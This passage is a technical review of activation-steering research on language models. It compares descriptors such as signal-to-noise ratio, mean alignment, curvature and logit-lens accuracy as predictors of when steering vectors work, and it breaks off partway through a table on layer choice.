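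Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a similar curve for a simplified language model with no layers between the steered activation and the output. In this model, the probability of the target concept follows a tanh curve as α increases, while the probabilities of most individual tokens rise and then fall. When they steered eleven real models, the share of answers containing the concept mostly followed an S-shape. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely token.

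The same analysis covers damage to general performance, measured by how badly the model predicts ordinary text. In the simplified model, this loss has no first-order term in the steering strength α because training has already minimised it. For small α, the loss therefore rises with α² in every steering direction. The real models' loss curves had the same U-shape. A prediction based on the gradient of average loss would therefore be that steering does no damage, and estimating the actual damage requires second-order information.

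The effect of steering becomes simple to predict again at extreme strengths. Transformers rescale the activation before the output layer, so when αv is large enough, the rest of the activation has almost no influence on the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits then approach those obtained by applying the rescaling and the output layer to v alone. At α = 200, steering towards joy put "happiness" and "laughter" among the ten most likely next tokens. This forecast has little practical use because the output at this limit no longer depends on the prompt.

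Between these extremes, the error depends on H. Taylor's theorem bounds the error by a constant times α², so doubling the strength can quadruple the error. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz et al., 2026) uses a bound of this kind to convert the weight changes from fine-tuning into steering vectors. Adjusting the weight changes to keep the second derivatives small made the vectors more accurate.

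The curvature also varies greatly with direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated it for four behaviours at three layers of three models. In each of the 36 combinations, the largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. They then removed from each difference-of-means vector its component along the 15 most sharply curved directions. This took away only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.974. Scores on the first generated token barely changed, but longer answers showed the target behaviour better in all 25 combinations tested. Vectors with nearly the same direction therefore produced measurably different text.

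### Curved representations

The linear hypothesis is least natural for concepts that have an order or a cycle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts were small sums such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations over prompts with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve, or manifold, through the averages. They fitted another curve through the average output probabilities. Weekdays and months formed loops, and letters and ages formed open curves.

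They compared distances between activations with distances along the output curve. They then steered from one answer to another through 50 intermediate activations, either in a straight line or along the activation curve, and measured how far the outputs deviated from the unsteered model's outputs.

| Task | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Same, straight line | Departure from natural outputs, curved path | Same, straight path |
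|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved path, probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and in some tasks unrelated tokens became more likely near the midpoint than any single answer.

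Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse by specifying a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for these activations and 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

The low correlations in the straight-line column matter for forecasting because static descriptors often use the straight-line distance between class means. When the classes are ages, that distance is a poor predictor of how far apart the outputs are. The gradient also changes along a curve, so its value at Monday doesn't reliably predict its values along the rest of the path to Thursday. But the straight and curved paths start and end at the same activations, so the experiment compares the outputs along the way and doesn't test whether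 steering reaches its target. A straight line may work well enough for refusal and sycophancy, which have no obvious sequence of intermediate values. Braun suggests that one vector probably approximates a behaviour badly when the activation differences from individual examples point in different directions.

### Different vectors with the same effect

The first-order formula also implies that many vectors can have the same effect. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of the gradients of all the logits. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ change the logits by the same amount to first order. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this argument to show that behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector. Adding v₀ can change a vector's length and its similarity to other directions, so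 descriptors based on these quantities would give different predictions for vectors with the same effect.

The proof requires directions to which the output is insensitive, and the evidence that real models have many of them is indirect. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations from 200 prompts varied substantially along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, regardless of how sensitive the model is to the rest. Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether these directions match the ones in the proof.

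Their behavioural tests are more direct. For five traits, such as formality and politeness, they added random vectors at right angles to v and scored the outputs with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, depending on the model. They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors along the main axis of variation in the same activations. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The differences would also be small if neither vector changed the trait much.

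The logits show that these vectors are not fully interchangeable. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as steering itself did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. The classifiers detected little of this change because they measure only the trait. So vectors with the same effect on the target behaviour may have different side effects, and a descriptor that fails to predict the effect on the target behaviour could still help predict the side effects.

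### Steering far outside the natural range

Most static descriptors come from activations that the model produces without steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether successful steering recreates such activations. The steering uses function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads (components that move information between token positions) over prompts that demonstrate a task. A correct prompt gives ten examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a query. A shuffled prompt pairs the same words wrongly, so it no longer demonstrates the task. The researchers steered the model on shuffled prompts to restore the right answer.

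If steering recreates the natural activation, then copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled prompt at the steered layer (patching) should restore the answer. The steering vector should also work when scaled down to the size of the difference between the two prompts' activations.

Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model. Qwen2.5-7B converted present tense to past, and Llama-3.1-8B translated into Spanish. As a reference, they patched the final token's activation at the steered layer and every later layer, which produced the right answer on every prompt. The table gives each intervention's effect on the log-probability margin between the right answer and an alternative, as a share of the effect of this patching.

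| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at all remaining layers (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Patch at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the same length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

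Neither prediction held. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

The weak effect at natural size is consistent with the first-order argument, which predicts that a push 77 times smaller will have an effect 77 times smaller. For Qwen, that prediction is 0.544/77, or 0.007, which matches the measured value. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.03, within the 95% interval around the measured 0.017. The 95% intervals for both models also include zero, so these results are weak evidence of proportionality.

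A more direct test suggests instead that the gradient at the unsteered activation explains almost none of what steering does at full strength. Shih and colleagues removed from each steering vector the component that accounts for its first-order effect on the margin. The result hardly changed, at 0.545 in Qwen and 0.796 in Llama. A nearly perpendicular vector with the same first-order effect as the original achieved only 0.097 and −0.137. The researchers don't rely on this test because rounding errors of about 0.0001 in matching the vectors' lengths exceeded their preset tolerance of 0.00001.

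They also examined an edit that does change a value the model later uses. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to track a state through a sequence of moves, then altered the part of the activation that holds one bit of the state. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same kind. In the first version, a function vector produced the desired next state 64% of the time, but its median cosine similarity to the successful edit was only 0.25.

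The language experiments cover one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. They patched only the final token, so earlier tokens or later layers may hold the missing information. Within these limits, the results suggest that natural activations can be a poor basis for predicting the effects of strong steering. In QSAR terms, which Shih and colleagues do not use, such predictions apply a descriptor fitted to natural variation far outside its applicability domain. In Qwen, another task's vector worked about as well as the intended one, although a random direction was much weaker.

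The problem should be smaller for difference-of-means vectors at modest strengths. At α = 1, such a vector moves the activation by exactly the average difference between the two classes. Tan and colleagues never used an α above 1.5. Descriptors measured on natural activations are more likely to predict steering effects at these strengths than at the strengths function vectors needed.

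## Do well-separated activations make better steering vectors?

If the two groups of activations behind a difference-of-means vector lie far apart relative to their spread, the vector plausibly captures something consistent about the behaviour. In studies of multiple-choice questions, steering was stronger when the groups were better separated, but a study of free text across 50 behaviours found no relation. However, the researchers measured separation in different ways, and in the multiple-choice studies the vector's length affects both the separation measure and the measured steering effect.

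### Five descriptors

Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations for question i, so that the steering vector v is the average of the dᵢ. Bhattarai and Alhanai define a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

The numerator is the squared distance between the two group means. Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the groups' covariance matrices, and the trace Tr adds up the variances of the activation's entries. If the means are 2 units apart and the variances of the two groups sum to 20, the ratio is 2²/20 = 0.2.

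Mean alignment is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences:

alignment = (1/n) Σ (v · dᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖dᵢ‖)

It equals 1 when all the differences point the same way. It stays above 0 when they are unrelated, because each difference contributes to the average. For n differences of equal length at right angles to one another, it is 1/√n, or about 0.06 for 250 questions.

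The discriminability index d′ looks only at the line through the two means. One projects every activation onto that line and computes

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m and s² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. In the example above, suppose that each group has a variance of only 0.25 along the line. Then d′ = 2/0.5 = 4, and the groups hardly overlap. The same data can therefore have a low signal-to-noise ratio and a high d′, because the ratio also counts variance in the thousands of directions at right angles to v.

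Manifold capacity measures how easily a flat boundary separates the groups. It is 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions at which random projections of the two groups are separable with high probability. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the differences dᵢ vary in, not how separable the groups are. It uses the distances from each dᵢ to its two nearest neighbours.

### Agreement across 36 behaviours

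Braun and colleagues computed alignment and d′ for their 36 datasets at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat, and steered the model on 500 held-out questions per dataset. Datasets with higher alignment had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable answers, as did datasets with higher d′. In the six most steerable datasets, the average effect was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector, and 9.5% to 22.5% of answers moved the wrong way, compared with about half in the six least steerable datasets.

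Braun also found that the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The steering vector is shorter because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the dᵢ have the same length, alignment equals ‖v‖/‖dᵢ‖, so these ratios correspond to alignments of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Some of the cancellation comes from randomising the answer letters, because whatever distinguishes A from B changes sign between questions and largely drops out of the average.

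How separated two groups of activations look depends on the direction along which one measures. Braun also projected the activations onto directions chosen to separate the groups, using logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which accounts for the groups' spread. Along these directions, the groups barely overlapped even in a dataset that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour cleanly, because he fitted the directions to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. With fewer points than dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random. Across datasets, d′ along the LDA direction did not correlate significantly with d′ along the difference-of-means line.

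Comparing the seven prompt types is a harder test, because the descriptor changes while the behaviour stays the same. Braun and colleagues varied whether the prompt ended with the answer, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. Vectors from different prompt types for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. All seven types moved the answers in the intended direction on average, though 29% to 43% of answers were anti-steerable, and no type was clearly best. Datasets that steered well with one type tended to steer well with the others.

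Adding instructions and examples to the prompts made the activation differences from individual pairs agree much more. When Braun used an instruction and left out the answer, ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full data, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 for most datasets. Yet these vectors steered no better. A likely reason is that the same instruction precedes every question, so its wording adds the same component to every difference, whether or not the behaviour depends on that component. Alignment may therefore be useful for ranking behaviours under one type of prompt but not for identifying the best prompt. Braun cautions that all the test questions used the plain format without instructions, which may favour vectors built from similar prompts.

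### Six models and 38 datasets

Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the test to newer models and more kinds of data: 26 datasets about personas, 5 about truthfulness and 7 about safety. They used half of each dataset to build the vector and compute the descriptors, and the other half to measure Tan's slope. They repeated this at each layer and treated each dataset-layer pair as one observation. The table gives each descriptor's correlation with the slope, as Pearson's r followed by the rank correlation.

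| Model | Signal-to-noise | Mean alignment | Manifold capacity | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.21 / −0.08 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.30 / 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.39 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
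| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.05 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor. It is the best by Pearson's r in five of the six models, but mean alignment has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. The two are about equally good for predicting which of several behaviours will steer best.

A correlation pooled across layers and datasets could be high simply because some layers have both better separation and stronger steering for every behaviour. Such a correlation would not help predict which behaviours are steerable. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore removed the average effect of each layer from both the descriptor and the slope, and correlated what was left. For the signal-to-noise ratio, the correlation across all models was 0.74, and the rank correlation was 0.72. So at a given layer, behaviours with better-separated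 activations tended to steer more strongly.

They also removed each dataset's average effect, so that the correlations show how well the ratio predicts which layer to steer for a given behaviour. Pearson's r was again 0.74, but the rank correlation was only 0.56, and in Qwen 3 14B it was 0.43. This gap can arise when a few very high values produce much of the linear correlation. If so, the ratio is better at identifying a group of good layers than at ranking the rest. In Qwen 3 14B, steering was strongest on average at layer 25, but the ratio's correlation with steerability across datasets peaked at layer 38, which one would probably not choose to steer.

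The signal-to-noise ratio correlated positively with the slope within each of the three kinds of data, with r between 0.58 and 0.90. Intrinsic dimension had a positive Pearson correlation with the slope for the safety datasets (0.40 to 0.62) and truthfulness (0.19 to 0.55), but a negative one for the personas (−0.07 to −0.29). A predictor based on intrinsic dimension and fitted to the safety datasets would therefore have had the wrong sign for personas. The correlation with intrinsic dimension also nearly vanished after the control for layers.

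### A test with a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of "agreeableness" in a language model, or whether there is one. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore made artificial activations in which they knew the direction by construction. Each activation is a sum

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ

where v₀ is the target direction and the vᵢ are background features, of which only a random 20 to 120 are active at a time. Positive and negative examples differ only in the average value of α. From 400 pairs, they computed a difference-of-means vector and its cosine similarity with v₀. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this similarity. Its correlation with the number of active background features was −0.33, and it had no correlation with how much the features overlapped.

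They conclude that separation predicts steerability because it tracks how well the vector recovers the true direction. The artificial data do show this link, but simple arithmetic nearly guarantees it. Averaging n independent pairs leaves random noise in v with a squared length of about (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)/n. If this noise is the only error, the cosine similarity π between v and v₀ satisfies

π² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

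With 400 pairs, π is about 0.71 at a ratio of 0.005 and about 0.99 at a ratio of 0.2. Above a ratio of 0.2, better separation can hardly improve the recovery.

The same reasoning suggests that sampling noise explains little of the variation between real behaviours. In one of Braun's poorly steerable datasets, individual differences are four times as long as the vector, so their variance is about 15 times the vector's squared length. Averaging the 250 differences he uses reduces this to 0.06 times the squared length, so the vector should have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the one that unlimited data would give. This is consistent with his own resampling, in which 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector on most datasets. If these vectors miss the right direction, the more likely cause is a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix,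 such as a second trait that always accompanies the first in the examples. The artificial data contain no such second trait. The experiment also involves no model to steer, so it can't show that recovering v₀ makes steering work.

### Longer vectors

To first order, the slope is the average of ∇m(h)·v, where ∇m(h) is the gradient of the behaviour's score. Writing u for the vector of length 1 in the same direction as v gives

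slope ≈ ‖v‖ × average of ∇m(h)·u

A longer vector therefore has a steeper slope even if the model is no more sensitive to its direction. The signal-to-noise ratio also increases with the vector's length, because it has ‖v‖² in its numerator. Suppose two behaviours have equally spread activations and the model is equally sensitive to both directions, but the means are twice as far apart for the second behaviour. The second will have four times the ratio and twice the slope. The ratio and the slope would correlate across behaviours by construction.

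Mean alignment has the same problem, although it doesn't appear to depend on length. When the individual differences have similar lengths, the length of v is roughly their typical length times the mean alignment, so low alignment means a short vector. In Braun's data, the differences were also somewhat longer in the more steerable datasets, which further lengthens v.

None of the multiple-choice studies removed the effect of vector length. Tan and colleagues, Braun and colleagues, and Bhattarai and Alhanai all multiply the raw mean difference by α, which Braun and colleagues set to 1 in most experiments. This doesn't matter to someone who will always steer with the raw vector at α = 1, since a short vector will have less effect. But anyone free to choose α can double it to make up for a vector half as long. For them, a correlation that came only from length would predict which strength to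 use, not whether steering can work.

Vector length is part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. For the persona datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated the slope with the ratio's numerator alone, which is the squared length of the vector. Pearson's r was between 0.60 and 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, and in Qwen 3 4B the squared length correlated more strongly with the slope than the full ratio did (0.67 against 0.58). In the two Llama models, r was only −0.03 and 0.12 for the squared length, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the full ratio. These figures pool all layers, and activations in many transformers grow with depth, so length may partly reflect which layer a vector comes from. Dividing each slope by the length of its vector, or steering with vectors of equal length, would test the role of length more directly.

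The share of anti-steerable answers is better evidence that the descriptors capture more than vector length. The datasets with high alignment and high d′ had fewer answers that moved the wrong way, which is the failure users of steering most want to avoid. Length can't easily explain this, because multiplying a vector by a positive number changes, to first order, the size of its effect on a question but not the sign.

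### A null result in free text

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, all at layer 15. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviour such as deception, personas such as pirates, formatting habits and impersonations of public figures. The model wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4.1 scored each one from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the behaviour. Separation had almost no correlation with the average score (r = −0.045, rank correlation −0.122). With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for r is about −0.32 to 0.24, so a small sample can't explain the gap between this result and the correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 in the multiple-choice studies.

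Bas and Novak are less clear about what they mean by separation. They describe it once as the difference between the positive and negative activations, and once as the difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples. The second version measures how clearly the example texts differ and involves no activations. They may have used this version in their regression, where a slope of −0.055 and an r of −0.045 imply that the standard deviation of separation was about 0.8 times that of the trait score, as one might expect if both were on the same scale of 0 to 100. If so, the result is not evidence about the geometry of activations.

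If they did use the distance between activations, their result is less surprising than it looks. They did not divide by any measure of spread, so the closest comparison is the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai also found an r of −0.03 for that numerator on Llama 3.1 8B, although its rank correlation was 0.49.

Bas and Novak also correlate separation with the trait score after steering, while the multiple-choice studies use the change that steering causes. An already agreeable model will score highly on agreeableness even if the vector has no effect. Differences in steering strength may also confound the correlation. Bas and Novak tried values of α from 1 to 20, mention no normalisation, and found that trait scores rose and then fell as α increased. At a fixed α, a longer vector is more likely to overshoot the peak, so length could raise the score for some behaviours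 and lower it for others.

Another possible explanation is the free-text format. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also had a language model score free answers, but they measured agreement in direction. For each concept, they used 5 pairs of opposing prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 differences in activations per layer, taken at the last token of the prompt. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of differences. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with high agreement. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8% on average.

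Robertson and colleagues also compared concepts by "granularity", which is high when the direction of the difference changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (r = −0.46) and needed more trials (r = 0.44). The best score comes from a search over layers and over strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, so a larger α could compensate for a short vector. This suggests that consistency of direction matters in free text for reasons other than its effect on the vector's length. Granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variance in best scores, a weaker relation than in the multiple-choice studies, but the descriptors and endpoints differ too much to attribute the gap to the format.

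Robertson and colleagues argue that because Bas and Novak steered every concept at one layer, their results don't distinguish a poor vector from a poor choice of layer. Robertson's group found that the best layer varied considerably between concepts, whereas Tan's group found nearly the same best layer for most multiple-choice datasets, so a fixed layer could do more harm in free text. But the fixed layer can't be the whole explanation in general, since Braun and colleagues also used a single layer and did find a relation between separation and steering.

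The range of behaviours may also matter. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering scored an average of 90.8 for personality traits but 51.4 for public figures, while prompting the same model scored 87.9 and 89.1. They suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life. Activations for "answer as Marie Curie" may well be easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, and if so, good separation would occur alongside poor steering. The multiple-choice datasets contain few behaviours like this, and a model can choose between two given answers without recalling a biography.

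The results most likely conflict because Bas and Novak used a different measure of the activations to predict a different steering outcome. To test whether the range of behaviours also matters, one could compute alignment and the signal-to-noise ratio on their 50 behaviours and correlate both with the change in trait score.

### Where the activations come from

All these descriptors depend on which activations the researcher records. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the source of the vector. They tested three models and 20 target behaviours, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. The source text was an instruction and question, an answer that showed the behaviour, or both. From each text they took either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. A steered answer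 counted as a success if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. The table gives the success rate at the best layers and strength, averaged over models and methods of building the vector.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Texts that consist entirely of the behaviour gave the worst vectors. Ye and colleagues argue that activations recorded just before the model produces the behaviour are a good source because they reflect what the model is about to do. Activations recorded afterwards may only reflect what the text already contains. The advantage held when they chose the settings on separate questions instead of the test questions. The last token of the prompt still beat the average over the answer by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model.

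Difference-of-means vectors are an exception to the average result across methods. In Gemma-2-9B, averaging activations over the prompt and answer gave these vectors a success rate of 0.786, using the last token of the prompt gave 0.767, and averaging over the answer alone gave 0.324.

Ye and colleagues argue that prompts with answers gave good results because a model writing in an angry tone is also preparing to continue in that tone, so an average over the text would include some of that preparation. To test this, they found the main direction in activations recorded just before the behaviour and removed it from the vectors built from prompts with answers. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points. They also tried 16 tasks in which the behaviour ends as soon as it appears, such as giving the antonym of a word. On these tasks, activations from before the answer steered far better than an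 average over text that included the answer.

Activations from just before the behaviour also carry information unrelated to the target, such as the question and the chat format. Ye and colleagues removed it by running the model on the final question and the start of the reply, without the instruction and examples, and subtracting the resulting activation. For vectors built by averaging, this gave higher success rates than ordinary negative examples did, with increases from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama, and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen.

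Ye and colleagues did not compute separation, but their results suggest a case where it could fail to predict steering. Answers full of emoji are easy to distinguish from plain ones, so activations averaged over the answers would probably separate well, even though answer-only vectors steer poorly. In their multiple-choice experiments, Braun and colleagues recorded the activation after the answer letter for some prompt types and before it for others, and neither choice steered clearly better. The point of extraction may matter less when the whole behaviour is a single letter.

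## Does steering work where the model's output layer can already read the concept?

Unlike measures of separation, the logit lens takes account of how a model turns its activations into words. If it ranks the right word first partway through the model, the concept lies along directions that the output layer responds to, and steering along them should change the next word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, by Jayadev Billa, tests this idea on concepts with one-word answers, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia. Forecasts based on the logit lens are good at identifying concepts that won't respond to steering but less consistent at ranking the rest. They also miss some vectors that act through the model's later layers.

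### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa computes three numbers at every layer and calls them the Linear Accessibility Profile. The main one is the accuracy of the logit lens. For each prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of", one takes the activation h at layer ℓ, applies the model's final normalisation (a rescaling) and its output matrix W_U, and checks whether the correct token gets the highest score:

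A_lin(ℓ) = share of prompts where the top entry of W_U · norm(h) is the correct token

This requires no training and adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the model once. Gemma-2-2B, Google's small open model, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing would score almost zero.

The probe gap measures how much the plain lens's accuracy improves when a small neural network learns to correct the activation before it reaches the output layer. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 1.00, a gap of 0.72. A large gap shows only that the output layer cannot yet use the information. Billa interprets it as a sign that the model encodes the concept nonlinearly, but the network may simply have learned a linear change of coordinates. Some of the gap may also be memorisation, because the formula averages over all prompts, including the 80% used to train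 the network.

The third number, λ, measures sensitivity to random perturbations. Billa adds ten random vectors, each 1% as long as the activation, and divides the resulting change in the logits by the vector's length. Steering tended to work badly at layers with high λ. In three of five concept families, ranking the layers by λ was more accurate than ranking them by lens accuracy. However, λ can fall with depth while steering improves, and Billa controlled for depth only when testing lens accuracy.

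Together, lens accuracy and the probe gap suggest which steering method to use. If even the network can't recover the answer, no method should work. If the network can recover it but the lens can't, a difference-of-means vector should fail. An SAE feature might work in that case, but Billa did not test this. If the lens can recover the answer, a difference-of-means vector should be enough.

### The output-alignment argument

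Let C(h) be the logits that the normalisation and output matrix produce from an activation h. Billa argues that C is approximately linear:

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

Steering should then raise the target token's probability if C(v) gives that token a high score. For example, suppose the rows of W_U for "Europe" and "Asia" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the normalisation, the vector v = (2, −1) adds 2 to the logit of "Europe" and subtracts 1 from that of "Asia". When the lens already gives "Europe" for European countries and "Asia" for Asian ones, subtracting the mean activation for the Asian countries from the mean for the European ones will usually produce a vector with this kind of effect.

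The argument leaves out the layers between the steered one and the output. Again ignoring the normalisation, steering changes the logits to first order by αW_U J v, where J is the Jacobian that describes how a small change at the steered layer affects the last one. If the later layers swapped the two entries in the example, the same vector would raise "Asia" by 2 and lower "Europe" by 1. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, the logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix. That assumption is most plausible near the end of the model, where little computation remains.

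*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead estimates J by averaging it over token positions and a thousand prompts. This "Jacobian lens" gives each token a direction at each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that these directions can be used as steering vectors, whereas the logit lens is mainly a decoding tool. A forecast based on W_U J v would therefore keep the alignment argument but drop its weakest assumption, although the Jacobian lens is noisy in early layers.

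Billa tested the argument by correlating the target token's score in C(v) with the steering effect, and found rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. Lens accuracy correlated more strongly with the effect, at 0.86 to 0.90. This is odd if alignment is the whole explanation, because C(v) measures the vector's alignment more directly. Billa suggests that lens accuracy captures how the whole concept is organised in the output space.

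Lens accuracy also reflects whether the model can answer the prompts correctly. At the best layer, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly, and at most 0.17 on the others. The model's accuracy might therefore predict steering about as well as lens accuracy does, without access to activations. Billa does not compare the two predictors, but *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between unsteered accuracy and steering success for vectors that make a model perform a task.

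### Results on controlled concepts

Billa found no reliable correlation across a more mixed set of concepts, then built 25 concept families with a common design. Each family has two one-token answers, such as "metal" and "wood", with about 22 items per answer in four sentence templates. Billa added the difference-of-means vector for one answer to prompts whose answer was the other word, and recorded the largest rise in the target's probability at any layer. The results cover 24 families in Gemma-2-2B and 23 in each of four other models. In Pythia, for example, two families were excluded because a target word took more than one token.

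The table gives the rank correlation between peak lens accuracy and the steering effect, with the number of families in brackets.

| Model | All controlled families | Families with lens accuracy above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

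The last column matters because many families have both a lens accuracy and a steering effect near zero, and this cluster alone can produce a high correlation. Billa acknowledges this floor effect. Above the floor, the correlations for Pythia and Gemma are weak enough that, with so few families, they could be due to chance. Billa describes the problem as one of smaller models, but Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the five, has the highest correlation.

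Billa recommends against steering concepts whose peak lens accuracy is below 0.05, and considers steering viable above 0.1. In Gemma, steering never raised the target's probability by more than 0.008 in the eight families below 0.05. In the families above 0.1, the rise ranged from 0.006 to 0.198. The lower threshold is therefore more useful than the upper one, though Billa based both partly on Gemma's results.

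Parity (odd or even) is the clearest exception. Its lens accuracy was 0.27, but steering had almost no effect. When Billa passed the steering vector through the output layer, "odd" ranked below 13,000th among all tokens. Gender is a less clear exception because the paper gives two different figures for it. In the text, Billa reports a rise of only 0.012 and attributes this to the model already giving "she" a probability of about 0.4, but the results table lists a rise of 0.151, the third-largest in Gemma. Billa doesn't discuss another exception, telling plants from animals, which had a lens accuracy of 0.49 but a rise of only 0.038.

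These exceptions may have a common cause. In a family with two equally frequent answers, a lens that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, and no controlled family in Gemma scored higher than that. Accuracy in this range could show only that the model predicts one of the two words, not that it distinguishes the right one from the wrong one. A steering vector depends on the difference between the answers, so it requires that distinction.

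Vector length is a possible confounder here too, since Billa adds the raw vectors. The paper lists lengths for ten concepts, from 2.4 to 149. Across these ten, the steering effect has a rank correlation of 0.68 with length and 0.55 with lens accuracy. Ten concepts are too few to tell which predicts the effect better.

Lens accuracy measured in one model also predicted steering in another. Lens accuracy in Gemma had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 with steering effects in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, nearly as high as the correlations using those models' own lens accuracy. This could help researchers screen concepts on a small model. It also suggests that much of what lens accuracy measures is a property of the concept and its prompts rather than of the model, as Tan and colleagues concluded about steerability.

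### Choosing the layer

To test whether the lens can find the best layer for a given concept, Billa used five larger families and steered at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the effect at the layer each rule chose, as a percentage of the effect at the best layer. The second column gives the number of prompts with the target answer.

| Family | Target prompts | Logit lens | Logit lens, last layer excluded | Always layer 24 | Tuned lens |
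|---|---|---|---|---|---|
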